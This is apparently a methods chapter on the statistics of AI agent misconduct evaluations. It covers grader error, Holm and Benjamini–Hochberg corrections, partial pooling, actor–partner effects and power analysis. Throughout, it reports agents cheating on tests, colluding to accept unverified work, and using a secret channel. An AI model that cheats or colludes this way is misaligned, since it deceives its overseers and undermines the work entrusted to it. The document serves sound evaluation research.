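In a small experiment, it is usually better to reduce the grader's role than to correct for its errors. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, counts violations that software can verify and uses a grader only for the remaining cases. It reports the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis, not as the main result. When there are 15 flags, people can read them all and remove the false alarms. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged texts. If a sample of 200 contains no violations, then by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of all unflagged texts could still contain one, which is more than the 0.5% that the grader found.

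### Asking the same grader again

Some researchers run a grader several times on each text and take the majority verdict. This would remove nearly all errors if the errors were independent, but a grader that misclassifies a text once tends to do so again.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how strongly repeated verdicts agree. Seven language models judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per item and under three different prompts. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, after separating right answers from wrong ones. By the design-effect formula, ten verdicts on an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

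Asking the grader for more verdicts adds little, since at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand would carry less information than two independent ones. Ignoring the correlation also distorts estimates of the grader's error rates. Zhang and Martinez estimated these rates without human labels, using a statistical model that treated repeated verdicts as independent. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, their 95% interval for the false-positive rate did not contain the value calculated from human labels.

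The study covers a single kind of task, so the exact correlations may not apply to graders of misconduct. Still, asking a grader the same question repeatedly mostly shows how consistent it is, and finding out how often it is right requires human labels on more texts.

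## How should several models be compared?

An upper limit on misconduct describes a single model, but most evaluations also rank several models. Suppose first that every run uses only one model, as in the example. Four models give six pairs to compare, and K models give K(K − 1)/2.

Each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If no models differ and six independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive, called the *family-wise error rate*, is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. For 20 tests it is 64% (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2012, *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*).

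Comparisons between pairs of models are not independent, because an unlucky set of runs for model A affects every comparison that includes A. This makes the chance of at least one false positive somewhat lower than it would be if the comparisons were independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports at least one false positive in 19% of cases in a simulation of four equally accurate models answering 400 shared questions.

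### Which comparisons form a family?

A correction depends on how many tests it covers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) usefully defines a family as any set of tests from which the researcher could have chosen a winner. An experimenter who compares all four models with each other and reports only the largest difference has therefore made six comparisons.

The same applies to rankings. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on a test with 14,042 questions. A ranking of nine models has eight gaps between neighbours, but it implies 36 comparisons. After correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps were not significant, although each would have been on its own. (Only total scores were public. With the answers to each question, a paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.)

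A narrower question reduces the number of comparisons in the family. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) compares a new model with ten existing ones. Eleven models form 55 pairs, but the researchers named the ten comparisons with their own model as the primary family in advance and treated the other analyses as secondary. The timing matters because an experimenter who defines the family after seeing the results can always limit it to the significant comparisons.

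### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, a p-value must be at most 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, to count as significant. The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so six tests at this threshold have a family-wise error rate of at most 5%, whether or not they are independent.

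*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that result and all later ones count as not significant.

Six tests by Cahyono show the steps. Cahyono replaced one member of a colluding pair with a fresh agent of a different model while the reward for accepting work continued, and did this for all six combinations of three models. Each test compares 15 saved histories to check whether both agents accepted unverified work sooner than two fresh agents of the same two models did. The p-values below, recalculated from the counts, have more digits than the published ones.

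| Remaining colluder | Newcomer | p | Holm threshold | Significant by Holm? | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 0.0005 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | Yes | 0.003 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Gemini | 0.0078 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Yes | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 0.0117 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes | 0.047 |
| Gemini | GPT-6-Luna | 0.0215 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | No, stop here | 0.064 |
| GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | 0.0386 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | No | 0.077 |
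| DeepSeek | GPT-6-Luna | 0.18 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | No | 0.18 |

Five of the six results are significant without a correction, three with Holm and two with Bonferroni. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 6, the next smallest by 5, and so on. If a product is smaller than the adjusted p-value before it, it is replaced by that value. This is why all three non-significant gaps in Chandrahas's ranking have the same adjusted p-value, 0.065.

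The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* gives a weaker guarantee because it controls only the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The m p-values are ranked from smallest to largest. The procedure finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × 0.05/m, and counts the results ranked 1 to k as significant. In the table, the fifth p-value (0.0386) is below 5 × 0.05/6, or 0.0417, so five results remain significant.

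The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits a search through thousands of candidates, where a few false leads do little harm. It is less suitable for claiming that a named model cheats more than its competitors, because a single false positive would be a serious error. It also guarantees control of the false discovery rate only when the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain way, and comparisons between all pairs of models may not meet that condition. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) therefore uses Holm's correction for its six pairwise tests and Benjamini–Hochberg only to check whether the conclusions depend on the stricter correction. The same approach is sensible for small agent experiments.

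Correcting for multiple tests can remove only the results it should. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of 16 tests were significant before Holm correction and six after. The test that lost significance was a negative control, where no effect was expected.

Some results are borderline. Mandujano Reyes compared six real models with similar scores on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after it. One of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the strictest threshold of 0.0033, when tested with a mixed-effects model instead of a paired test.

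### An overall test and a comparison with one control

Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with a single test of whether the models differ at all, and comparing pairs only if that test is significant. Like a paired test, the overall test benefits when the models answer the same questions. For the six models, it gave p = 0.013 without matching answers by question and p = 0.0005 with matching. Agent experiments can get a similar benefit by running every model on the same seeds.

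Pairwise tests still need the correction after a significant overall test. If model D cheats in every run and the other three models are alike, the overall test will almost always be significant. Uncorrected tests of the three pairs among the other models then produce at least one false positive about 12% of the time. This procedure controls the family-wise error rate when all models are alike but not when some differ, which statisticians call *weak* control. Bonferroni and Holm have *strong* control, which holds in both cases.

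When one model is the natural reference, such as the version already in use, *Dunnett's test* compares each of the others with it. Four models then need three comparisons instead of six. The test also takes into account that these comparisons are correlated because they share the reference model's runs. With eight runs per model, a difference must be about 2.48 standard errors to be significant, compared with 2.55 for Bonferroni with three tests and 2.84 for Bonferroni with all six pairs. Most of the reduction from 2.84 comes from making fewer comparisons. Because every comparison uses the reference model, it should have more runs than each of the others, ideally about √3 times as many when there are three other models.

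Dunnett's test assumes normal results and equal variances, and the example data meet neither assumption. Three exact permutation tests with Holm's correction are safer here.

### Several outcomes for the same runs

An experiment with only two models can also involve many tests, if it measures cheating, collusion and false reports. These outcomes are usually correlated, which makes Bonferroni and Holm stricter than necessary. A permutation test can take the correlation into account without estimating it:

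1. For each outcome, calculate the difference between the models and divide it by its standard deviation over all possible reassignments of runs. This puts the outcomes on a common scale.
2. Reassign whole runs to the two models, keeping all outcomes of a run together, and record the largest scaled difference for any outcome, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat step 2 for every possible reassignment.
4. The corrected p-value of an outcome is the share of reassignments whose largest scaled difference is at least as large as the observed difference for that outcome.

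In the example, the two outcomes could be the share of agents who cheat and whether a run contains any cheating. Their scaled differences are 1.68 and 1.12. The corrected p-values are 0.20 and 0.57, the same as without correction, whereas Bonferroni would give 0.40 and 1. Including the second outcome does not raise the first outcome's p-value, because the second scaled difference can exceed 1.68 only when all four runs with cheating are assigned to the same group, and then the first exceeds 1.68 too. With unrelated outcomes, the correction would be about as large as Bonferroni's.

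*Permutation-based multiple testing corrections for p-values and confidence intervals* (Watson, Akinyemi and Hemming, 2021) adapts this method to medical trials that randomise whole clinics or villages. Like Holm's procedure, the adapted method works in steps. If the largest difference is significant, it repeats the comparison with the remaining outcomes. In simulations with seven clusters per group, 20 people per cluster, two outcomes and no real effects, the usual output of a mixed-effects model gave a false positive in 15.8% of cases. Permutation tests reduced this to about 10% without correction for multiple tests, and to about 5% with any of the corrections studied. Small samples and multiple tests are therefore separate problems, and correcting for the number of tests does not fix a standard error that is too small.

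In that simulation, the stepwise method's confidence intervals were about 5% narrower than Bonferroni's. Its advantage grows as the outcomes become more correlated. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) shows that a single-step relative of the method is optimal in large problems, but we can infer little from this about experiments with eight runs.

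When comparing pairs among four models, it is better to permute only the runs of the two models being compared, and then apply Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Reassigning runs among all four models at once is less safe because it assumes that all four are alike. If model D behaves very differently, its runs distort the comparison between A and B.

### Strict thresholds and few runs

The smallest possible p-value of a permutation test depends on the number of runs, and the threshold for significance depends on the number of comparisons. If there are too few runs for the number of comparisons, no outcome of the experiment can be significant. The table shows the fewest runs per model with which the most extreme result would pass the first step of Holm's procedure.

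| Models | All pairs | Strictest threshold | Fewest runs per model | Comparisons with one control | Strictest threshold | Fewest runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.0167 | 5 | 2 | 0.0250 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0083 | 5 | 3 | 0.0167 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0050 | 6 | 4 | 0.0125 | 5 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.0018 | 7 | 7 | 0.0071 | 6 |
| 11 | 55 | 0.0009 | 7 | 10 | 0.0050 | 6 |

With four models, five runs of each are barely enough to find a significant difference between two models, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.0079 and the corrected threshold is 0.0083. With five models, five runs of each can't produce a significant difference between any pair under this correction, even if one model cheats in every run and another never does. Benjamini–Hochberg could still find differences if at least two of the ten pairs reached 0.0079, because its threshold for the second rank is 0.01.

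These minimums are enough only if the two models' results do not overlap at all, which is unlikely when misconduct is rare. With eight runs per model and six pairs to compare, a model would have to cheat in at least six runs to differ significantly from one that never cheated (p = 0.0070), and Model A cheated in only three.

Confidence intervals need the same correction if readers will compare them and pick out the largest difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* prefers intervals for pairwise differences to p-values because intervals show the size of an effect. If A and B were two of four models being compared, Bonferroni would replace the 95% interval for their difference with a 99.2% interval. Using Welch's method, the wider interval would run from −27 to 82 percentage points instead of −8 to 63.

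### Partial pooling

Gelman and colleagues reject correcting p-values. They argue that two treatments are hardly ever exactly equal, so a false positive in the strict sense is rarely the error to worry about. They consider it worse to get the direction of a difference wrong or to overstate its size. They recommend a multilevel model, which moves the estimates towards each other instead of widening the intervals. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

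In its simplest form, for models whose true rates follow a normal distribution,

pooled estimate = overall mean + B × (model's own estimate − overall mean), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across models and s is the standard error of the model's own estimate. If the models hardly differ or the estimate is imprecise, B is small and the estimate moves most of the way to the mean.

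The case for pooling is strongest when someone will single out the worst of many models. That model's observed rate is probably higher than its true rate, because bad luck helped make it look the worst, and pooling corrects for this on average. Gelman and colleagues illustrate the method with a programme for premature infants at eight sites. Seven effects were significant without correction and five with a Bonferroni correction, which widens every interval. The multilevel model instead drew the eight estimates closer together. Pooling also makes estimates based on little data more stable. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses it to estimate how individual agents in a group differ. In *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, hierarchical Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates on a benchmark for agents.

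But partial pooling can hide a model that is different. Suppose the experimenter tests model A together with five models that all have model B's results. Model A's own estimate is 30% with a standard error of 15.1 points. If τ is 10 points, the overall mean is about 4% and model A's pooled estimate is 12%. If τ is 30 points, the pooled estimate is 25%. Six models are too few to estimate τ precisely, so whether model A looks alarming may depend on the prior.

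Pooling moves the estimates for models with occasional outbreaks the most, because their runs vary most and so their standard errors are largest. The other five models each have a standard error of only 2.5 points, so their estimates hardly move. Pooling assumes that, before seeing the data, the experimenter has no reason to expect any particular model to stand out. That is doubtful if one of the six had unusual training. Using a distribution with heavier tails than the normal leaves an unusual model's estimate closer to its original value. Another safeguard is to limit how far an estimate can move. A limit of one standard error, for instance, would keep model A at 15% or above.

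Pooling in a hierarchical model does not guarantee a low family-wise error rate. Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, analysed 201,600 simulated data sets with 5, 10 or 20 groups. When pooling was weak or moderate, even slightly unequal sample sizes could push the rate above 5%. Stronger pooling reduced false positives but missed more real differences. Researchers who want to control the family-wise error rate therefore cannot assume that a hierarchical model makes corrections unnecessary. This does not refute Gelman and colleagues, who do not aim to control that rate.

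Reports on misconduct should therefore give each model's own estimate next to the pooled one. Pooling helps describe many models together, but accusing one named model requires a test that does not pool its data with other models' data.

### Choices made after seeing the data

Corrections for multiple comparisons cover only the tests that the researcher counts. An unplanned choice of outcome, exclusion rule or stopping time adds uncounted tests, even if the researcher runs only one analysis.

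In Cahyono's replacement experiment, the number of significant results depends heavily on which outcome is tested. When the outcome is the first joint acceptance, five of the six combinations are significant before correction and three after Holm correction. When it is full re-formation of collusion, which requires two joint acceptances, two are significant before correction and one after. If both outcomes are treated as one family of 12 tests, only the combination of a Gemini colluder and a DeepSeek newcomer remains significant, on both outcomes. Cahyono reports both sets of results, but a reader who saw only the first would think the evidence was stronger.

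Exclusion rules can have an even larger effect. Suppose the experimenter in the example drops runs in which no agent opened the test file, reasoning that those agents had no real opportunity to cheat. If this removes three of model A's clean runs and none of model B's, model A is left with cheating in three of five runs, and the permutation p-value falls from 0.20 to 45/1,287, or 0.035. The rule removes runs because of how the agents behaved, even though staying away from the test file is good behavior.

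Stopping as soon as the result becomes significant also raises the false positive rate. With normally distributed data and no real difference, testing at the 0.05 level after each fifth of the planned runs gives a false positive 14% of the time. Early stopping is fine if it is planned and the significance thresholds account for the repeated tests. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes Bayesian rules that stop testing a question once a model's answers to it are consistent, and spend the remaining budget on less certain questions. Such rules can stop too early when misconduct is rare, because a few clean runs look consistent even if the next run would contain an outbreak.

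Researchers can legitimately follow up a striking result if they report that they chose it for that reason. Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models with ten seeds each and found that a secret channel had no significant average effect on collusion in the agents' actions. They then picked GPT-4.1-mini, which had shown a large effect, and extended it to 50 seeds, which gave a one-sided p-value of 0.022. Multiplying this by 19, the number of models they could have picked, gives 0.41. They rightly call the result exploratory. A cleaner follow-up would test only the 40 new seeds, because the first ten had already influenced the choice of model.

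The simplest protection is to name one primary outcome and one primary comparison before the first run. This keeps the full 0.05 threshold for the question that matters most. Guidelines for medical trials have long recommended it. Watson and colleagues object that a single outcome can't summarise a complex intervention, and that combining several into one score requires arbitrary weights. They prefer several outcomes with a proper correction.

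The argument for one primary outcome is stronger for agent experiments with few runs, because stricter thresholds would further reduce their already low statistical power. If two outcomes matter, the experimenter can put them in a fixed order and test the second only if the first is significant, which needs no correction. A claim that requires every outcome to be significant, such as "model A both cheats more and colludes more than model B", needs no correction either. The report should label all other results as exploratory and give the number of analyses.

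### Models that share a run

All comparisons so far used separate groups for each model. An experimenter can also put agents of models A and B in the same run. Each run then gives one difference between the two models' cheating rates. Anything that affects all agents in the run equally, such as a hard problem or a writable test file, cancels out, so a precise estimate may need fewer runs.

Mixed runs do not show how a model's agents would behave in a group that used only that model. If one of model A's agents starts to cheat and model B's agents copy it, both models have the same cheating rate, although model A caused all the misconduct. This is called *interference*, which means that the outcome for one agent depends on which models the others use. An estimate from mixed runs, however precise, describes that mixture and may not hold for groups of a single model or for another mixture. For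 example, each model's record in the simulated town that combined four models describes how it behaved in that particular mix.

Cahyono's experiment without the reward shows such an influence directly, because colluders from two models broke the rule less often with a new partner even though their memories were the same. GPT-6-Luna colluders accepted unverified work in 88% of their verdicts with their former partners, but in 73% with a fresh agent that always refused. For Gemini colluders, the rate fell from 100% to 56%. The rate fell in 12 of 15 histories for each of these two models, while DeepSeek's colluders hardly changed.

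### The actor–partner model

The *actor–partner model* separates an agent's own tendency from the influence of its partners. For agent i in run j,

cheating rate = α + a × (agent uses model A) + p × (share of the other agents that use model A) + u_j

The *actor effect* a is the change in an agent's cheating rate when that agent uses model A instead of model B. The *partner effect* p is the change in the agent's cheating rate when all its partners use model A instead of model B. As before, u_j is a run effect shared by all agents in the run.

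The equation gives a rate of α + a + p for every agent in a group with only model A and α for every agent in a group with only model B, so comparing separate groups measures a + p. In a mixed group of m agents, an agent of model A has one fewer partner of model A than an agent of model B, so the difference between the two models within the run is a − p/(m − 1). If model A makes its partners cheat more than model B does (p > 0), the comparison within a run understates the actor effect a and the comparison between separate groups overstates it.

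In the example, the separate groups differ by 27.5 points, so a + p = 27.5. If mixed runs of five agents gave a difference of 10 points, then a − p/4 = 10, so p would be 14 points and a would be 13.5. About half of the 27.5-point difference would then come from how the agents influence each other.

This calculation assumes that partners affect both models equally and that each additional agent of model A has the same effect. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, one agent may be enough to reveal a cheat to all the others, in which case a second would add nothing. To check, the experimenter needs to run groups with different numbers of model A agents, such as zero, one, three and five.

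Researchers should randomly assign the composition of each run and the seat or role of each model within it. Otherwise the mixed groups might get the harder problems, or model A might always speak first. With random assignment, a permutation test can reassign compositions among runs.

The right comparison depends on the decision. An operator who will replace a whole team of model B with model A needs a comparison between teams made up entirely of each model. An operator who will add a single model A agent to an existing team needs runs with exactly that mixture, and should count the whole team's misconduct, since the new agent may behave well and still change how the others behave. Nakamura and colleagues used single-model teams in most of their experiments and left mixed teams to future work.

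### Collusion between different models

Cahyono replaced one of two colluding agents while the reward continued, and tested every combination of three models, which is rare. When the newcomer was a different model from the remaining colluder, collusion re-formed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Between two fresh agents of the same two models, it formed in 38 of 90. The remaining colluder made collusion more frequent in all six combinations. The 90 replacement runs come from only 45 histories, each used with two different newcomers.

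Cahyono concludes that the newcomer's model sets the pace. The newcomers' rates of accepting unverified work, which include replacements by the same model, mostly support this:

| Newcomer | GPT-6-Luna colluder | DeepSeek colluder | Gemini colluder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 40% | 57% | 33% | 43% |
| DeepSeek | 75% | 79% | 78% | 77% |
| Gemini | 40% | 68% | 49% | 52% |
| Average | 52% | 68% | 53% | |

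The averages differ by up to 34 points between newcomer models (the actor effect) and by up to 16 points between colluder models (the partner effect). The partner effect depends on the newcomer model. DeepSeek newcomers accept about equally often beside any colluder, but Gemini newcomers accept much more often beside a DeepSeek colluder than beside a GPT-6-Luna one.

Comparisons within a column are more reliable, because all newcomers placed with a given colluder model joined the same 15 histories. For example, GPT-6-Luna colluders colluded more often with a DeepSeek newcomer than with one of their own model in 12 of 15 histories (p = 0.013). The same was true of Gemini colluders in 13 of 15 histories (p < 0.001). Colluders of both other models colluded less often with a GPT-6-Luna newcomer than with one of their own model. Comparisons within a row also involve different histories and tasks,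 so the partner effect is less certain.

For collusion, however, the colluder's model seems to matter as much as the newcomer's. In runs that mixed two models, collusion re-formed in 27 of 30 with a DeepSeek newcomer and in 21 of 30 each with Gemini and GPT-6-Luna newcomers. Grouped by the colluder's model, the counts were 29 of 30 for DeepSeek, 22 for Gemini and 18 for GPT-6-Luna. Both the colluder and the newcomer must accept, so reluctance in either can delay collusion.

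Comparing models within the same runs can be misleading, as the pairings of GPT-6-Luna and Gemini show. When GPT-6-Luna was the colluder and Gemini the newcomer, they accepted unverified work at similar rates, 36% and 40%. When the roles were reversed, Gemini accepted it 79% of the time and GPT-6-Luna 33%. Gemini's rate was therefore 4 points higher in one arrangement and 46 points higher in the other. An experimenter who tried only one arrangement could not tell how much of the difference came from the models and how much from their roles.

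## How many runs are enough?

The number of runs an experiment needs depends on how much results vary between runs, how small a difference matters, and what each run costs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a labour market, uses ten runs per condition by default and five in its robustness checks. Depending on the question, five or ten runs can be more than enough or nearly useless.

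### Why more agents can't replace more runs

Suppose an experiment has k runs of m agents. Let v be the variance of a single agent's outcome and r the intraclass correlation. Dividing the variance of one run's average by k gives

variance of the misconduct rate = (v / k) × [r + (1 − r) / m]

Adding agents shrinks only the second term in the brackets. However many agents each run has, the variance can't fall below vr / k. For a misconduct rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors are:

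| Design | Agents in total | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 runs of 5 agents | 40 | 12.5 |
| 8 runs of 50 agents | 400 | 11.6 |
| 8 runs, unlimited agents | – | 11.5 |
| 16 runs of 5 agents | 80 | 8.9 |

Going from 5 to 50 agents per run cuts the variance by 15%. Doubling the number of runs halves it.

The floor also sets a minimum number of runs. Planners of medical trials calculate the equivalent minimum by multiplying the number of independent people they would need in each group by the correlation. In *A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units*, 139 people per group and a correlation of 0.03 give a minimum of five units per group. Detecting a difference like the one in the example (30% against 2.5%) with 80% power would take about 24 independent agents per model. If both models had model A's correlation of 0.73, an experimenter would need at least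 18 runs per model, even with unlimited agents in each run.

With few runs, even a modest correlation between agents in the same run can make 80% power unattainable, however many agents each run has. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five clusters per group can't reach 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation once the correlation within clusters exceeds 0.079.

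### The cheapest split between runs and agents

Starting a run often has a fixed cost, such as setting up the environment. Call this cost c, and let a be the cost of each agent. A budget B then pays for B / (c + am) runs, so

variance = (v / B) × (c + am) × [r + (1 − r) / m]

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m. The term arm grows with the number of agents, and c(1 − r) / m shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

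m = √[(c / a) × (1 − r) / r]

Raudenbush (1997), in *Statistical Analysis and Optimal Design for Cluster Randomized Trials*, worked out this kind of allocation for trials that randomise whole groups. The formula for group size doesn't include the budget, so List et al. (2011) advise experimenters to choose the group size first and then buy as many groups as the money allows.

If a run costs $10 to start and each agent costs $2, the group size that gives the most precise estimate for a given budget is about two agents when the correlation between agents in the same run is 0.5, and about seven when it is 0.1. With $880, an experimenter could buy 8 runs of 50 agents or 44 runs of 5. At a correlation of 0.5, the estimate from the 44 smaller runs has about a fifth of the variance of the estimate from the 8 larger ones.

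The number of measurements per subject only needs to be close to the optimum. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a medical example in which each patient costs 60 and each measurement 10. The optimum under the formula is 3.7 measurements per patient. Designs with three, four and five measurements per patient cost 8,640, 8,400 and 8,580 for the same power, while a design with one costs 12,180.

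When agents share a chat, the cost per agent usually rises with group size. Each agent reads what all the others write, so the total text read grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. This makes large groups even worse value for money.

### Group size is part of what is studied

The cost formula assumes that adding agents doesn't change how they behave. That is reasonable for patients who happen to attend the same clinic, but not for agents that influence each other. Group therapy has the same difficulty, because the treatment may require a certain group size. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* explains that planners can then choose only the number of groups.

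*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of group size in a simple coordination game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. After enough encounters, the whole group usually settles on one word. The study covers four language models and eleven pairs of words.

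An agent with such a short memory can be in only 1,365 different states. Flint and colleagues recorded each model's word probabilities in every state and used these records to simulate groups, after checking that the results closely matched those from calling the models directly. This made it practical to run 1,000 simulations of 24 agents for every model and word pair, and to study groups of thousands.

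With GPT-4o, a single agent had no clear preference between "White" and "African". Groups did, and the preference depended on their size:

| Agents in the group | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on "African" | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |

In a small group, a word that gains a chance lead in the first encounters soon spreads to everyone. In a large group, these chance leads average out, and a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome. A researcher who used 100 agents instead of three would therefore see much less variation between runs, but the rate would be 98%, so the larger group would not give a more precise estimate of the 60% rate in groups of three.

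Group size can reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay". Groups favoured "gay" only when they had at least six members, so an experiment with five agents would have missed the reversal.

The game involves no tools or misconduct, and any two agents can meet, so these particular group sizes don't carry over to cheating. Flint and colleagues conclude that researchers can't assume, without testing, that group size doesn't matter for collusion or deception. We therefore recommend choosing the group size that matches the intended use and spending the remaining budget on runs. The cost formula helps only when several sizes would answer the question equally well.

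### Scenarios as a third level

Runs of the same scenario share its difficulty and its temptations. With s scenarios, k runs of each and m agents per run,

variance of the overall rate = S / s + R / (sk) + A / (skm)

Here S is the variance between scenarios, R the variance between runs of the same scenario, and A the variance between agents in the same run. More runs per scenario shrink the second and third terms but leave S / s unchanged.

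Suppose the rate is 30%, and scenarios, runs and agents account for 30%, 40% and 30% of the variance. An experimenter can afford 40 runs of five agents:

| Design | Standard error for scenarios of this kind (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 40 runs | 25.6 |
| 8 scenarios, 5 runs each | 10.1 |
| 40 scenarios, 1 run each | 6.3 |

The first design uses a single scenario, and the standard error of the rate in that scenario is only about 4.9 points. No other standard error can be calculated from those data, because one scenario gives no information about how much scenarios differ. A report could easily present the 4.9 points, wrongly, as the uncertainty about cheating in general.

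Running many scenarios once each gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate, but separating S from R requires at least two runs of some scenarios. Mustahsan and colleagues also favour more benchmark questions over more attempts at each. If the variance between questions is five times the variance between attempts, dividing 400 attempts evenly among 100 questions instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%.

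Differences between scenarios can account for a large share of the variance. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed simulated data samples and drew yes-or-no conclusions. Variation between repeated runs on the same sample accounted for 26% to 46% of the variance of a single decision, depending on the model. Differences between samples accounted for the rest.

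*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models in five two-player games, with opponents serving as the scenarios. The gap between two models varies from opponent to opponent, and extra seeds don't reduce that variation. The share of model pairs with a detectable difference stopped rising at about 150 seeds. In one game, 20 seeds were enough to rank 95% of model pairs in the same order as 300 seeds did, while another game needed 200.

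### The chance of seeing misconduct at all

Before comparing models, an experimenter may simply want to know whether misconduct occurs. If a share q of runs contains it, the chance that at least one of k runs does is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For misconduct in 10% of runs:

| Runs | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing any misconduct | 27% | 41% | 57% | 81% | 95% |

If 1% of runs contain misconduct, it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of observing at least one that does. The number of agents doesn't appear in this calculation because q is the probability that a whole run, with a given number of agents, contains misconduct.

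### Power by simulation

For comparisons between models, simulation is the most flexible way to find the power of a design. The procedure resembles the earlier check for false positives, but the simulated models now differ:

1. Choose misconduct rates that differ by the smallest amount worth detecting, and several plausible correlations, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.
2. Generate the runs, for example from a beta distribution with the chosen correlation, and apply the planned test, including any correction for multiple comparisons. The share of significant results is the power.
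3. Increase the number of runs until the power is acceptable at every correlation.

Suppose that, on average, 30% of model A's agents cheat, and that model B's agents never do. The result of the permutation test on run averages then depends only on how many of model A's runs contain any cheating, so this case can be calculated exactly. The table assumes five agents per run and uses a beta-binomial model for the middle correlation.

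| Runs per model | Runs with cheating needed for p < 0.05 | Power, r = 0 | Power, r = 0.5 | Power, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 23% | 3% |
| 8 | 5 | 97% | 44% | 6% |
| 12 | 5 | over 99% | 87% | 28% |
| 16 | 5 | over 99% | 98% | 55% |
| 24 | 5 | over 99% | over 99% | 89% |

If all the agents in a run act alike, an experiment with eight runs almost never produces a significant result, although an experimenter who assumed the agents were independent would consider eight runs more than enough. A significant result requires cheating in at least five of the eight runs, so the observed rate would be at least 62.5%, more than double the true rate of 30%.

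An extra run can lower power. At a correlation of 1, going from 24 to 25 runs per model lowers it from 89% to 81%, because a significant result then requires six runs with cheating instead of five. This is a reason to compare the power at a few nearby run counts before choosing one.

A simulation is useful only if it matches the real design. An earlier version of *AgentFairBench* (2026) simulated one model call per condition, although the actual test averaged two or three calls. The corrected figures were about twice as favourable. The first simulation in *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) was too optimistic because it pooled eight prompts and three models. For a comparison within one prompt and one model, with five runs per condition and a large effect, the power was only 15% to 23%.

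Researchers who already have runs can add a known effect to them instead of simulating data from an assumed distribution. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) randomly divides twelve runs of one agent into two groups of six and makes a random set of attacks fail in one group. For one model, a randomization test detected an added effect of 2 percentage points in 74.5% of cases, compared with 12.8% for a test that used a single run per group. This method keeps the real variation between runs only to the extent that the twelve runs represent it.

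### Minimum detectable effects

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that an experiment would detect with a given power, usually 80%. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, it is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). The standard error in the example was 15.3 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 43 points, or slightly more because there were so few runs. The observed difference was 27.5 points, so the experiment was too small to reliably detect a true difference of that size.

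Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. An agent's success rate typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across runs. With that standard deviation, detecting a difference of 2 points takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes about 36. The runs differ so little because each one averages 500 separate tasks. Model A's runs have a standard deviation of 42.8 points, so advice about repeating benchmarks doesn't apply to groups that share a task.

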